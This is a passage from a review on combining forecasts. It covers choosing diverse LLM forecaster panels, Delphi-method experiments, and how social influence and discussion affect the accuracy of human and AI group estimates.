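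They then removed each member in turn and looked for the best team without it. Removing Grok made the best team about 1.7 points worse, and removing the specially trained model made it about 0.6 points worse. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini made it less than 0.1 points worse, because the two made such similar forecasts that other models could make up for the loss of either one. Grok was only third in accuracy by itself, but its forecasts differed more from Gemini's than GPT-5's or Kimi's did.

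Doubling the probability of the right answer on one question earns 100 points, so 1.7 points corresponds to about 1.2% more probability on the right answer (for example, 60.7% instead of 60%). Over 113 questions, this adds up to 192 points. Two questions on which Grok's dissent doubled the team's probability of the right answer would be enough to produce the whole effect.

Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team and scored it on the same questions, which inflates its lead. Under this method, removing a member can never improve the measured score, even if the member is useless. The researchers report no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking of the members as robust and the sizes of the effects as indicative, but even the ranking needs to be tested on new questions. The finding that GPT-5 and Gemini were nearly interchangeable is more secure, since it depends mostly on how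 close their forecasts were.

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) used 80% of their questions to choose panels of models and the remaining 20% to score them. They chose panels by mutual information, which measures in bits how much a panel's answers reduce uncertainty about the truth. A true/false question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, and a model that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits of it. Their greedy method starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the model that provides the most information beyond what the chosen ones already provide. To combine a panel's answers, they looked up which correct answer had most often accompanied that pattern of answers in the past.

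A simpler rule scores each candidate on its accuracy, minus a penalty for resembling models already on the panel. This penalizes good models too much. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The second model adds 0.06 bits of information to the first, but the simple rule scores it at −0.09. A coin flip adds no information and scores 0, so the rule would rank it above the second model. In the researchers' tests, the rule chose weak models early, including one that was right 67% of the time when the best was right 83% of the time.

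The tests used 12 models and 8,366 true/false questions made from medical exams. A panel of five models chosen greedily by mutual information was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. The four most accurate models were all from OpenAI, while the greedy method chose two OpenAI models and then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. The benefit over using a single model was modest, since the best model alone was wrong about 17% of the time. On a general-knowledge test, the best panels chosen by mutual information were wrong 14.1% of the time, compared with about 15% for the best single model.

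Better selection can't remove errors that all the candidates share. Turkmen and colleagues model each answer as depending partly on a hidden difficulty that affects every model and partly on chance. If every model has accuracy α and every pair has hidden correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited panel approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The floor exists because some questions are difficult enough to mislead more than half of the models, and adding models then only makes the wrong majority more certain. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the floor is 3% when ρ is 0.2, 13% when it is 0.55 (the average in the medical test) and 17% when it is 0.8.

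This method would be hard for forecasters to copy because they have few resolved questions. A lookup table for 12 true/false answers has 4,096 rows, and the medical panels became less accurate as they approached 12 models, even with about 6,700 questions to fill the table. A table for probabilities would need even more rows. With about a hundred questions, it is more realistic to add agents one at a time, based on how much each improves the Brier score of the mean forecast, and then check the panel on held-out questions. Learning a separate weight for each agent is more ambitious, and chance would affect the result more.

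### Where differences between agents come from

Models from different developers can still make similar errors. In Kohli's study, pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of 0.44, and pairs from different developers 0.39. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Turkmen and colleagues found a larger difference in the medical test, with hidden correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. The two studies may differ because Kohli had only two pairs from the same developer, while Turkmen and colleagues included several closely related OpenAI models. Designers should measure how much candidate models differ instead of relying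 on their brands.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can also help. Aitchison and colleagues mixed their fine-tuned model with Gemini and GPT-5, and the best mixture gave the fine-tuned model 56% of the weight. Mixing only Gemini and GPT-5 gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while including the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7. The training was also meant to improve accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model being more accurate and how much from it being different. All four researchers work at Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, and they tested only one fine-tuned model.

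Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources but seems to achieve little. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as 2,368 personas, each with a short biography of an economist or similar expert. For inflation in the current year, the personas' forecasts had a typical standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 among the human experts. For the following year, the figures were 0.04 and 0.24. The personas were also no more accurate than 100 runs without any persona.

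The researchers had kept only biographies that were neutral in tone and focused on the euro area, which removed the optimists and skeptics who might have disagreed most. They also note a contrary result from the American version of the survey, where Hansen and colleagues built personas from real participants' backgrounds and found that accuracy fell without them. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the answers left the effective number of judges between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

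Sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, makes repeated runs of one model differ. Averaging those runs cancels the randomness but not the model's consistent misjudgments. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.95, five runs count as only 1.04 independent agents. Even with a fairly high temperature of 1 and thousands of biographies, the persona study produced little spread. Raising the temperature doesn't make different models less alike either. When Kohli raised it from 0 to 0.5 for all nine models, the effective number of independent models went from 2.18 to 2.17.

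Agents can also differ in what they read, as they did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report both which models they used and how much the agents' evidence overlaps. In the persona study, every run received the same press release and economic figures, so the experiment can't show whether the personas failed to change how the model reasoned or the shared evidence left them little to disagree about.

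## What Delphi studies found about feedback between experts

Agents that have read different documents could learn from one another, as could human experts with different backgrounds, but both may copy one another instead. In the early 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, began developing the Delphi method to let experts exchange views without the usual distortions of a meeting.

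### How the procedure works

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three features that each guard against a problem with meetings. The experts answer questionnaires anonymously, which limits the influence of dominant individuals. How much people talk in a meeting has very little to do with how much they know. The experts also receive controlled feedback: the organizers summarize the answers between rounds and leave out talk that serves somebody's interests rather than the question. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median of the last round, so nobody has to give in for the group to reach a result. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists a fourth feature, repeated rounds, which let people change their minds.

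*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a full Delphi exercise with four questionnaires. The first collects estimates. The organizers then work out the median and the quartiles, the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers, and show them to everyone. Experts outside the middle half can defend their answers or revise them. In the version Dalkey calls typical, the organizers edit the reasons given by experts with extreme answers and circulate them with the next set of statistics. They may then collect counterarguments in a further round.

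RAND tried the method on a military question, and the results stayed secret for ten years until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published an account in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. The aim, quoted in Skulmoski (2007), was for experts to take the view of a Soviet planner, choose the best industrial targets in the United States and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. The seven experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360, so the ratio of highest to lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

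Nobody knows whether the experts' estimates also became more accurate, because there was no war to check them against. The range would have narrowed in much the same way if the experts had learned nothing and just moved towards the middle.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

To measure accuracy, Dalkey needed questions whose answers the researchers knew and the participants did not. The questions came from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, and the participants were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They knew so little that their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After the first round, they saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers and answered again. The table shows how many times the group's median then moved closer to the truth or further away, along with three smaller comparisons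 from the same series.

| What happened between the two answers | Median improved | Unchanged | Median worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students saw the median and quartiles (eleven groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Students only thought again (two groups) | 13 | 11 | 16 |
| The same two groups then saw the median and quartiles | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Students discussed the question in twos and threes, after feedback (one group) | 9 | 3 | 8 |

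When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time, and no group had more losses than gains. Dalkey concluded that the feedback caused the improvement, since students who reconsidered their answers without it did no better or got worse. The smaller comparisons support this only weakly. One of the two groups in the third row improved on six questions and worsened on six.

Face-to-face discussion did no better than the questionnaires. In one experiment, two groups of five graduate students answered some questions by discussion and others by questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussed answers on 7, a difference that is not statistically significant. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that could work however they liked were more accurate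 on 2. Campbell then brought the groups together to discuss a few of the indices. The Delphi groups' forecasts got worse in seven out of nine cases, while the other groups' forecasts improved in six out of nine. Perhaps the Delphi groups had already learned most of what they could from each other.

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies comparing Delphi with "statistical groups", in which people answer alone and the researcher averages their answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, it was more accurate in 5 studies and less accurate in 1, again with 2 ties. Leaving out ties, if Delphi made no difference, it would be more accurate by chance in at least 12 of 14 studies less than 1% of the time, and in at least 5 of 6 studies 11% of the time. The evidence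 that Delphi is more accurate than a plain average is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate than a meeting. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

Rowe and Wright also criticized the studies themselves. Laboratory versions of Delphi differed from the original in important ways, such as how much the panelists knew and what feedback they received. In RAND's almanac experiments, for example, students guessed at facts outside their fields, and most of them saw only three numbers between rounds. Rowe and Wright thought that a Delphi closer to the ideal might do better. But it might also do worse, because real experts should start closer to the truth, and Dalkey found that when a group's first median was very accurate, a second round tended to move it away from the true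 answer.

Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique that RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999) still described validation studies as scarce and said they often didn't report the conditions they were run under, which made it hard to tell which parts of Delphi improve accuracy.

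### Why the group's answer improves

Convergence alone can't improve the median. If every student had moved to the median, they would all have agreed, but the median would have stayed where it was. Similarly, moving everyone to the mean improves the members' average score but not the pooled forecast's score. This largely explains why individual scores improved a great deal in the almanac experiments while the group's accuracy improved only a little.

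The pooled answer changes if some people move more than others. Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. Suppose the true value is 100, four holdouts average 110 and four swingers average 170, so the group's mean is 140. If the swingers move halfway to that mean, their average falls to 155 and the group's falls to 132.5. The group's error drops from 40 to 32.5, even though nobody learned anything about the question. If the true value had been 170, the same movement would have raised the error from 30 to 37.5. This kind of movement improves the pooled answer only when the holdouts are closer to the truth.

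In RAND's data, panelists who kept their answers were more accurate than those who changed them. One explanation is that less expert panelists change their answers more because they realize how little they know. But holdouts could be more accurate without knowing more, because people whose answers are already close to the median have little reason to change them, and those answers are usually better than most. Dalkey partly addressed this problem by comparing students whose answers were equally far from the median. Those further from the truth still changed their answers more.

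However, the data do not show that the students knew when they were wrong. Those who rated themselves more competent were no more accurate as a group than all the students together. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) found that people with less confidence in a forecast were no more likely to change it, although it mentions an earlier study of Australian football forecasts in which low confidence was associated with changing a forecast.

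The other explanation is that feedback brings out information. Movement towards the mean alone could not have made the whole group more accurate than its holdouts on any question where it had been less accurate before. Yet the number of questions on which the whole group beat the holdouts rose from 94 to 125 after feedback. Dalkey inferred that the students had some knowledge they hadn't used in their first answers, but could not explain how a median and two quartiles drew it out. The effect is easier to explain when panelists also exchange reasons, since a reason can contain something the reader didn't know or had forgotten.

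Bolger and colleagues studied how a group's size and the variety of its reasons affect how people change their opinions. They asked 252 people ten yes/no questions about upcoming events, including whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After answering, each person saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, collected earlier from 30 people. Two thirds of the answers shown always disagreed with the person's own. People changed at most a little over one answer in ten, and about as many changes were for the worse as for the better.

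This is weak evidence that reasons don't help, because the experiment had no group that saw answers without reasons. The design also made it hard for reasons to help, since everyone who was right faced a majority for the wrong answer, whereas in a real panel where most people are right, most of the feedback supports the right answer. On most questions, more people started out right than wrong. If a third of first answers were wrong, equal numbers of good and bad changes would mean that people who were wrong changed their answers twice as often as people who were right. The reasons, or people's own doubts, may therefore have contained some information. The researchers did not test this, and on one question changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better.

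### The pull of the majority

Dalkey compared the students' revisions to the effect of two forces, a pull towards the truth and a much stronger pull towards the median. The further a student's answer lay from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, and many moved exactly to the nearest quartile. As a result, the answers converged faster than they improved, which Dalkey called "too much convergence". For a given amount of spread, the median was further from the truth in the second round than in the first.

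Agreement is a reasonable sign of accuracy in the first round, because the groups that agreed more were more accurate on average. After feedback, the same degree of agreement deserves less trust, because part of it comes from people having seen the median.

Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to conform. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology and found two pressures that remain in an anonymous panel: people want to fit in, and they treat other people's agreement as evidence. They also warn that a confident panelist may be signaling status rather than expertise. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants answered multiple-choice questions over several rounds and saw only a summary of the group's answers. They had an incentive to admit when they didn't know, but social influence on their answers was still substantial.

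The reluctance to change that Bolger and colleagues observed seems to contradict these results. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. A student who guesses 10,000 telephones and sees a median of a million can move partway, but someone who has answered "no" can only keep the answer or abandon it. Bolger and colleagues also suggest this explanation, and note that in practice most Delphi panels answer on a scale and change their answers substantially. Forecasters who exchange probabilities also answer on a scale, so their answers can drift a long way.

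### What to show the panel

Dalkey wanted students to revise their answers less toward the median and more toward the truth, so he proposed telling each student only the percentile of their answer. A student who learned that 90% of the group had guessed lower would have a reason to reconsider but no number to aim for. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran tested this on 20 questions in *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970). The students did no better than when they saw the median and quartiles.

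In one of the almanac experiments, sharing reasons did not make students more accurate either. Students whose answers fell outside the middle half wrote down why they had answered as they did, and the whole group read a summary of these reasons alongside the usual statistics, while a control group saw only the statistics. In an earlier experiment that also used reasons, the answers were best in the second round and got worse afterwards, but without a control group Dalkey couldn't tell whether the reasons caused the decline.

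Accuracy did rise by a statistically significant amount when Dalkey and colleagues added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, and the students changed more of their answers. This makes sense, because students with no special knowledge of African telephones can offer one another only more guesses. Dalkey had already suspected that "piling opinion on opinion" would bring rapidly diminishing returns while hard information might not. But the researchers chose which fact to add. In a forecasting panel, a member has to have the fact and mention it, and the others have to see that it matters. The AI agents in the study by Li and colleagues did this when one of them had documents showing that a summit had already taken place.

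Some changes to the questions gave promising but uncertain results. Two groups of students gave a range for each answer instead of a single number. In one group, the median improved on ten questions after feedback and worsened on only one, which was the best result in the series, but there was no control group. Asking students related questions first, to encourage them to consider more factors, seemed to help in one experiment and hurt in another.

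Another option is to show panelists each other's reasons but not their numbers. This is meant to stop them from drifting towards the median, but anyone who reads eight arguments for yes and two for no can still guess where the majority stands. Organizers could reduce this problem by merging reasons that make the same point. Another drawback is that panelists who don't know their answer is unusual have less reason to check it.

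RAND's experiments did not include this option, and later work has not settled the matter. Bolger and colleagues list the type and form of feedback among several practical questions that still lack laboratory evidence. They cite research on people making decisions with an adviser's help, which found that advice was much more persuasive when it came with reasons, and that written reasons worked better than spoken ones. That added persuasiveness would help only if good reasons persuade people more than bad ones.

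The amount of feedback may also matter. In one experiment, people changed their answers least often in simulated groups of about ten, and more often in smaller or larger ones. The researchers speculate that people weigh the arguments when there are few of them, but go by how many people hold each view when there are too many arguments to weigh. If so, sending panelists every reason in full could make them follow the majority more. The effect was small and the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, so the experiment needs repeating.

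### When to stop

*Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* describes three points at which a Delphi study can end: when the panelists agree, when their answers stop changing, or after a number of rounds set in advance.

Agreement is a poor criterion for stopping because repeated feedback tends to produce it whether or not anyone has learned anything. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most cases the spread of answers shrank with every round. Waiting for agreement also adds the most rounds to the questions on which people disagree most, so the pressure to conform lasts longest where a dissenter is most likely to have a point.

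Stability means that answers barely change between rounds, whether or not the forecasters agree. Suppose four forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.80 and 0.85, and in the next round 0.10, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.80. They still disagree widely, but their answers moved by only 0.025 on average and the mean is still 0.475. Another round would probably achieve little except to pressure someone into giving in. The organizers can stop and report the mean together with the split. The split is useful because two groups this far apart may have different facts or may be reading the question differently.

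To apply the rule, organizers need to track each person's answer as well as the median, which can stay the same while everyone converges on it. Stable answers can also be wrong. People may stop changing their answers because they have considered everything or because they are stubborn, and organizers can't tell which from the answers alone.

A fixed limit on rounds is simpler, and what little evidence exists favors a low one. In the four-round almanac experiment, accuracy peaked in the second round. For some questions, even one revision may be too many. Dalkey suggested that organizers could skip the second round for questions whose first-round medians they knew were already accurate. The spread of the first answers and the students' average rating of their own competence both gave clues to the median's accuracy, even when the correct answer was unknown. On questions where students rated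 themselves fairly highly, the median was off by about 15% when the answers were closest together and by about 40% when they were somewhat more spread out. The average rating was informative even though individual ratings couldn't identify the better students, probably because it reflected how hard the question was.

### Discussion followed by a private estimate

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", combines parts of Delphi with direct discussion between experts. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the steps. The organizers recruit a diverse group, and each expert researches the question alone and gives a private first estimate. The experts then see the group's estimates and discuss them with the help of a facilitator. Finally, each expert gives a second estimate, again privately and anonymously, and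 the organizers combine these mathematically. The experts revise only once, so the organizers don't have to decide when to stop. The experts also don't have to reach consensus, and someone who went along with the group in the discussion can still submit a different estimate.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, tested the protocol on geopolitical events and found that it performed well compared with both an equally weighted average and a prediction market. They say the discussion let people share and debate what they knew, and cleared up ambiguous wording. Ambiguous wording matters because two forecasters who agree about Putin's intentions can give very different probabilities that troops will enter "territory belonging to another country" if only one of them counts a disputed region. Averaging their numbers would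 combine answers to two different questions, and they couldn't detect this from any summary statistic.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* applied the method to forecasts of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The 76 participants, whose knowledge of the reef varied, worked remotely in eight randomly assigned groups. The study presents the method as a way to improve judgments within ordinary limits of time and money.

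Experts who have talked to one another are no longer independent, even if they make their second estimates in private. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examined this loss of independence in forecasts of geopolitical events and found that it was relatively modest and that improvements in group accuracy made up for it.

The formula for the effective number of forecasters shows roughly how large such improvements have to be. Suppose ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.4 before they talk and 0.5 afterwards. The error variance of their average rises from 0.46 to 0.55 times that of a single expert. To offset that, the discussion has to reduce each expert's own error variance by about 16%. Learning a fact that most of the group had missed could easily do that, but repeating what everyone already knew probably couldn't. In that case, the group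 would have been better off averaging its first estimates.

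## When contact between human forecasters helps or harms

Experiments on whether people should see one another's estimates seem to give conflicting results. In one well-known study, contact made groups more uniform and more confident but no more accurate. In others, people who compared numbers or argued did better than people who worked alone. Much of the conflict comes from confusing the accuracy of individuals with the accuracy of their average, and most of the rest comes from differences in who changes whose mind.

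### Less spread but no more accuracy

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put six factual questions to 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. One question was how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers. On two questions they saw no one else's answers, on two they saw the group's mean after each round, and on two they saw everyone's answers. They could not talk or give reasons.

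Both kinds of feedback greatly reduced the spread of the answers without significantly reducing the error of the group's average. The truth also moved nearer the edge of the range, so an observer counting outwards from the middle had to include about two more of the twelve answers before the range contained it. Yet students who had seen feedback gained confidence compared with those who had not. Close agreement and growing confidence in such a group would therefore not be signs of accuracy.

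Contact did not make the crowd's answer worse, although the title suggests it did. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, if the spread falls and the error of the average stays the same, the members' average error must have fallen. Farrell found this improvement in the same data. *Reply to Farrell* (2011) countered that better individual estimates can imply "collective tunnel vision". Both points are correct. As in Dalkey's almanac experiments, the members improved much more than their pooled answer did. The experiment therefore gives little reason to worry about the pooled number.

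The pooled error fell slightly, mostly when students saw the mean. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of their questions. A few huge guesses pulled the ordinary mean far above the truth, so the researchers pooled with the geometric mean instead. On a question about the number of murders, the ordinary mean was 838, the geometric mean was 174, and the correct figure was 198. Students who raised their estimates towards the inflated mean they were shown happened to bring the geometric mean closer to the truth. With a different bias, contact can just as easily reinforce the error. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, point out that contact in a biased crowd concentrates the estimates around the biased answer.

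### How private information disappears

The Zurich students all answered privately before they saw anything about the others' answers. When people instead answer one after another and see the earlier answers, they can have good reason to ignore their own information. Economists call this an information cascade, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and each forecaster has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The forecasters take turns saying "yes" or "no", and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue.

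1. The first forecaster's clue points to yes, so the answer is yes.
2. The second forecaster's clue also points to yes, and so does the answer. A clue for no would have cancelled the first one and led to a "no", so everyone can tell what the second clue was.
3. The third forecaster's clue points to no. Two clues for yes and one for no leave a 70% chance of yes, so the third forecaster says yes.

The third forecaster would have said yes with either clue, so the fourth learns nothing from that answer and faces the same choice. Everyone from then on says yes. A hundred yes answers then reflect only two clues, even though nobody has been careless or given in to pressure. Under these assumptions, cascades settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, while a majority vote of 99 private clues would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

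Private first answers prevent this, because every clue reaches the pool. Announcing probabilities can also work. The three forecasters would then say 70%, 84% and 70%, and the fourth could tell from the drop that the third clue pointed to no. But this requires people to know how good one another's clues are, which real forecasters seldom do. Participants in the network and small-group experiments described below also answered privately first, so those experiments can't show how much accuracy the precaution adds. The case for it rests on the reasoning above and on how little effort it takes.

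### Who moves the average

In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) reports an experiment with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in which 1,360 people estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar. Most were in networks of 40, where they first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own. Everyone had the same number of connections in 13 of the networks, while in another 13 one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. Control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

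| Type of group | Change in the error of the group's mean |
|---|---|
| Equal connections | 10% lower |
| Central person whose first answer pulled towards the truth | 43% lower |
| Central person whose first answer pulled away from it | 19% higher |
| No contact | No significant change |

In the equal networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43%, yet the mean became more accurate because people with larger errors revised more, as Dalkey's "swingers" had done. The correlation between error and size of revision was 0.41, and it was still 0.25 after the researchers controlled for how far each person was from their neighbors' average. The stronger this pattern was in a group, the more its mean improved.

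In the centralized networks, the result depended on the central person's first guess. If the true value is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who guesses 105 or 120 pulls the mean toward the true value, while one who guesses 70 pulls it further away. Across all the questions, these networks did not reliably improve accuracy.

Becker argues from simulations that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement like the one in the equal networks. That is plausible, but a later experiment suggests that the improvement isn't dependable either. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20, each of which answered one question. Half of the groups exchanged only numbers, over several rounds, and the other half chatted online for three minutes. The mean became more accurate in 45 of the 100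 groups that exchanged numbers and 54 of the 100 that chatted, and neither figure differs significantly from half. In the groups that exchanged numbers, the mean again tended to improve if the more accurate members changed their estimates little and to get worse if the less accurate ones did.

Chatting improved the mean more often when most members' first estimates were on the same side of it as the truth. For example, if five people guess 40, 50, 60, 70 and 280, the mean is 100. If the truth is 80, four of the five are on the truth's side of the mean, so a persuasive member picked at random will probably pull the group in the right direction. If the truth is 150, only the person who guessed 280 would pull it in the right direction. Chatting improved the mean in 69% of groups when most members started on the truth's side, and in 40% when most started on the other side. Becker and colleagues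 found 66% and 36% in older data. The starting positions made little difference to groups that exchanged only numbers.

The researchers explain this by arguing that discussion lets one person dominate. Groups that chatted were more likely to improve if their most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the group's initial estimate as the truth, and talkative members were no more accurate than quiet ones. A direct test of whether initial estimates matter more when a few people do most of the talking was inconclusive. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and also concluded that a network's structure can't be judged apart from the estimates people start with.

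An organizer can't use this finding to decide when to hold a discussion, because nobody knows beforehand which side of the group's mean the truth is on. Suppose five forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, for a mean of 0.26. A dominant member will probably pull the mean down, which helps if the event doesn't happen and hurts if it does. The organizer can instead limit how far any one person moves the group, so that the forecast depends less on who talks most.

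### Many small groups instead of one crowd

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, ran an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, and afterwards everyone answered all eight alone again. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers.

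Four groups of five people can beat a crowd of 1,400 because a larger crowd cancels individual errors but not a bias that its members share. Suppose people's guesses are 20 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 60. The mean of 1,400 guesses is then about 20 too high, for a squared error of about 400. If discussion halves the bias to 10 and the groups' answers have a standard deviation of 30, one group has an expected squared error of 10² + 30² = 1,000, much worse than the crowd's. Averaging four groups' answers reduces this to 10² + 30²/4 = 325, which is better than the crowd's. The real data had a similar pattern. The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers, but a single group did no better than five people answering separately.

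Dividing by four is valid only if the groups' errors are independent. Members of a group converge and come to share mistakes, but a bad argument in one group doesn't reach the others. Navajas and colleagues found that discussion reduced the variance of answers within groups and increased it between them. If errors have a correlation of 0.9 within a group and 0 between groups, twenty people in four groups of five count as 4.3 independent forecasters, compared with 1.1 if all twenty are in one group.

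Taking one person from each of twenty groups would be better still, since their errors would be independent and each person would have benefited from a discussion. When the researchers drew people's final answers from different groups instead of the same few, the average had 26% less error. But separating the groups can't remove errors that people bring with them. If everyone has read the same misleading article and errors in different groups have a correlation of 0.3, the twenty people in four groups count as only 2.2 independent people.

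The gain seems to have come from the discussion. On the four questions the groups didn't discuss, second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The researchers also simulated seven mechanical rules the groups might have followed, including taking the median and adopting the most confident member's answer. All seven were less accurate than the answers the groups agreed on. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants rated explanations of how they had reached agreement. They gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10, and averaging their estimates between 3.5 and 5.0.

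The main result comes from only four questions. Its very small p-values come from resampling the same answers a thousand times, so they don't show that other questions would give the same result. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) lists several replications with people and repeats the procedure with language models. The questions also differ from forecasts. Someone who works out a tower's height from its number of floors can persuade a group with an argument the others can check, but arguments about next year's election are harder to check.

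### Teams in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project tested how contact between forecasters affects real forecasts, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone, some to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some to join online teams of up to 25, where they could share articles, arguments and forecasts. The table shows average Brier scores, halved to match today's usual scale, for first-year volunteers who had no training in forecasting.

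| How people worked | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
| In a team | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.110 |

Seeing other people's forecasts helped a little, and working in a team helped more. The teams' lead grew over time, but this is only weak evidence that members helped each other by passing on news as it arrived. In the second year, untrained teams were already ahead by 0.04 in the first week. Team members who wrote more comments also forecast more accurately, but this may be because hard-working people do both.

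These scores are for individual forecasters, and Mellers and colleagues don't compare a team's pooled forecast with the pooled forecast of equally many people working alone. Teams also received extra instruction in explaining forecasts and criticizing one another constructively. The study is therefore strong evidence that a good team makes its members better forecasters, but only indirect evidence about pooling. Results from the elite teams, which the project formed from its 60 best first-year forecasters, are also hard to interpret. These teams scored 0.035 in the last week of a question, compared with 0.08 for ordinary teams, but the difference combines the effects of talent, effort and teamwork.

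Teams did not do better than individuals on every question. In September 2011, forecasters were asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, about as bad as saying 15% throughout, while untrained people working alone scored slightly better, at 0.66.

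### Facts that only one person knows

A team benefits from what its members know only if they mention it. Mellers and colleagues cite research, including a 1985 study by Stasser and Titus, on how groups fail to bring out information that only one member has. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. This is most harmful in what psychologists call a hidden profile, where the facts each member has point to one answer but all the facts together point to another.

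Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, and each fact either triples the odds of an event or cuts them to a third. All three know the same two facts against the event, and each also knows a different fact in its favor. With two facts against and one in favor, each forecaster says 25%. But together they have three facts in favor and two against, which should give 75%. Pooling their private forecasts gives 25%, and exchanging those forecasts would only reassure them, since all three agree. They can reach 75% only by exchanging the facts themselves.

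In an ordinary conversation, a fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up than a fact that only one person knows. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that everyone knows has a 66% chance of coming up in a group of three and a 97% chance in a group of ten. A fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance in either group. Organizers could reduce the imbalance by asking each person, before the discussion starts, to write down anything the others may not have seen.

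## Why AI agents converge when they see one another's answers

Researchers usually study discussion between AI agents as multi-agent debate. Several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again for a set number of rounds, and the most common final answer becomes the group's answer. A vote on the agents' first answers tends to beat a single agent, so the extra rounds are worthwhile only if debate does better than that vote.

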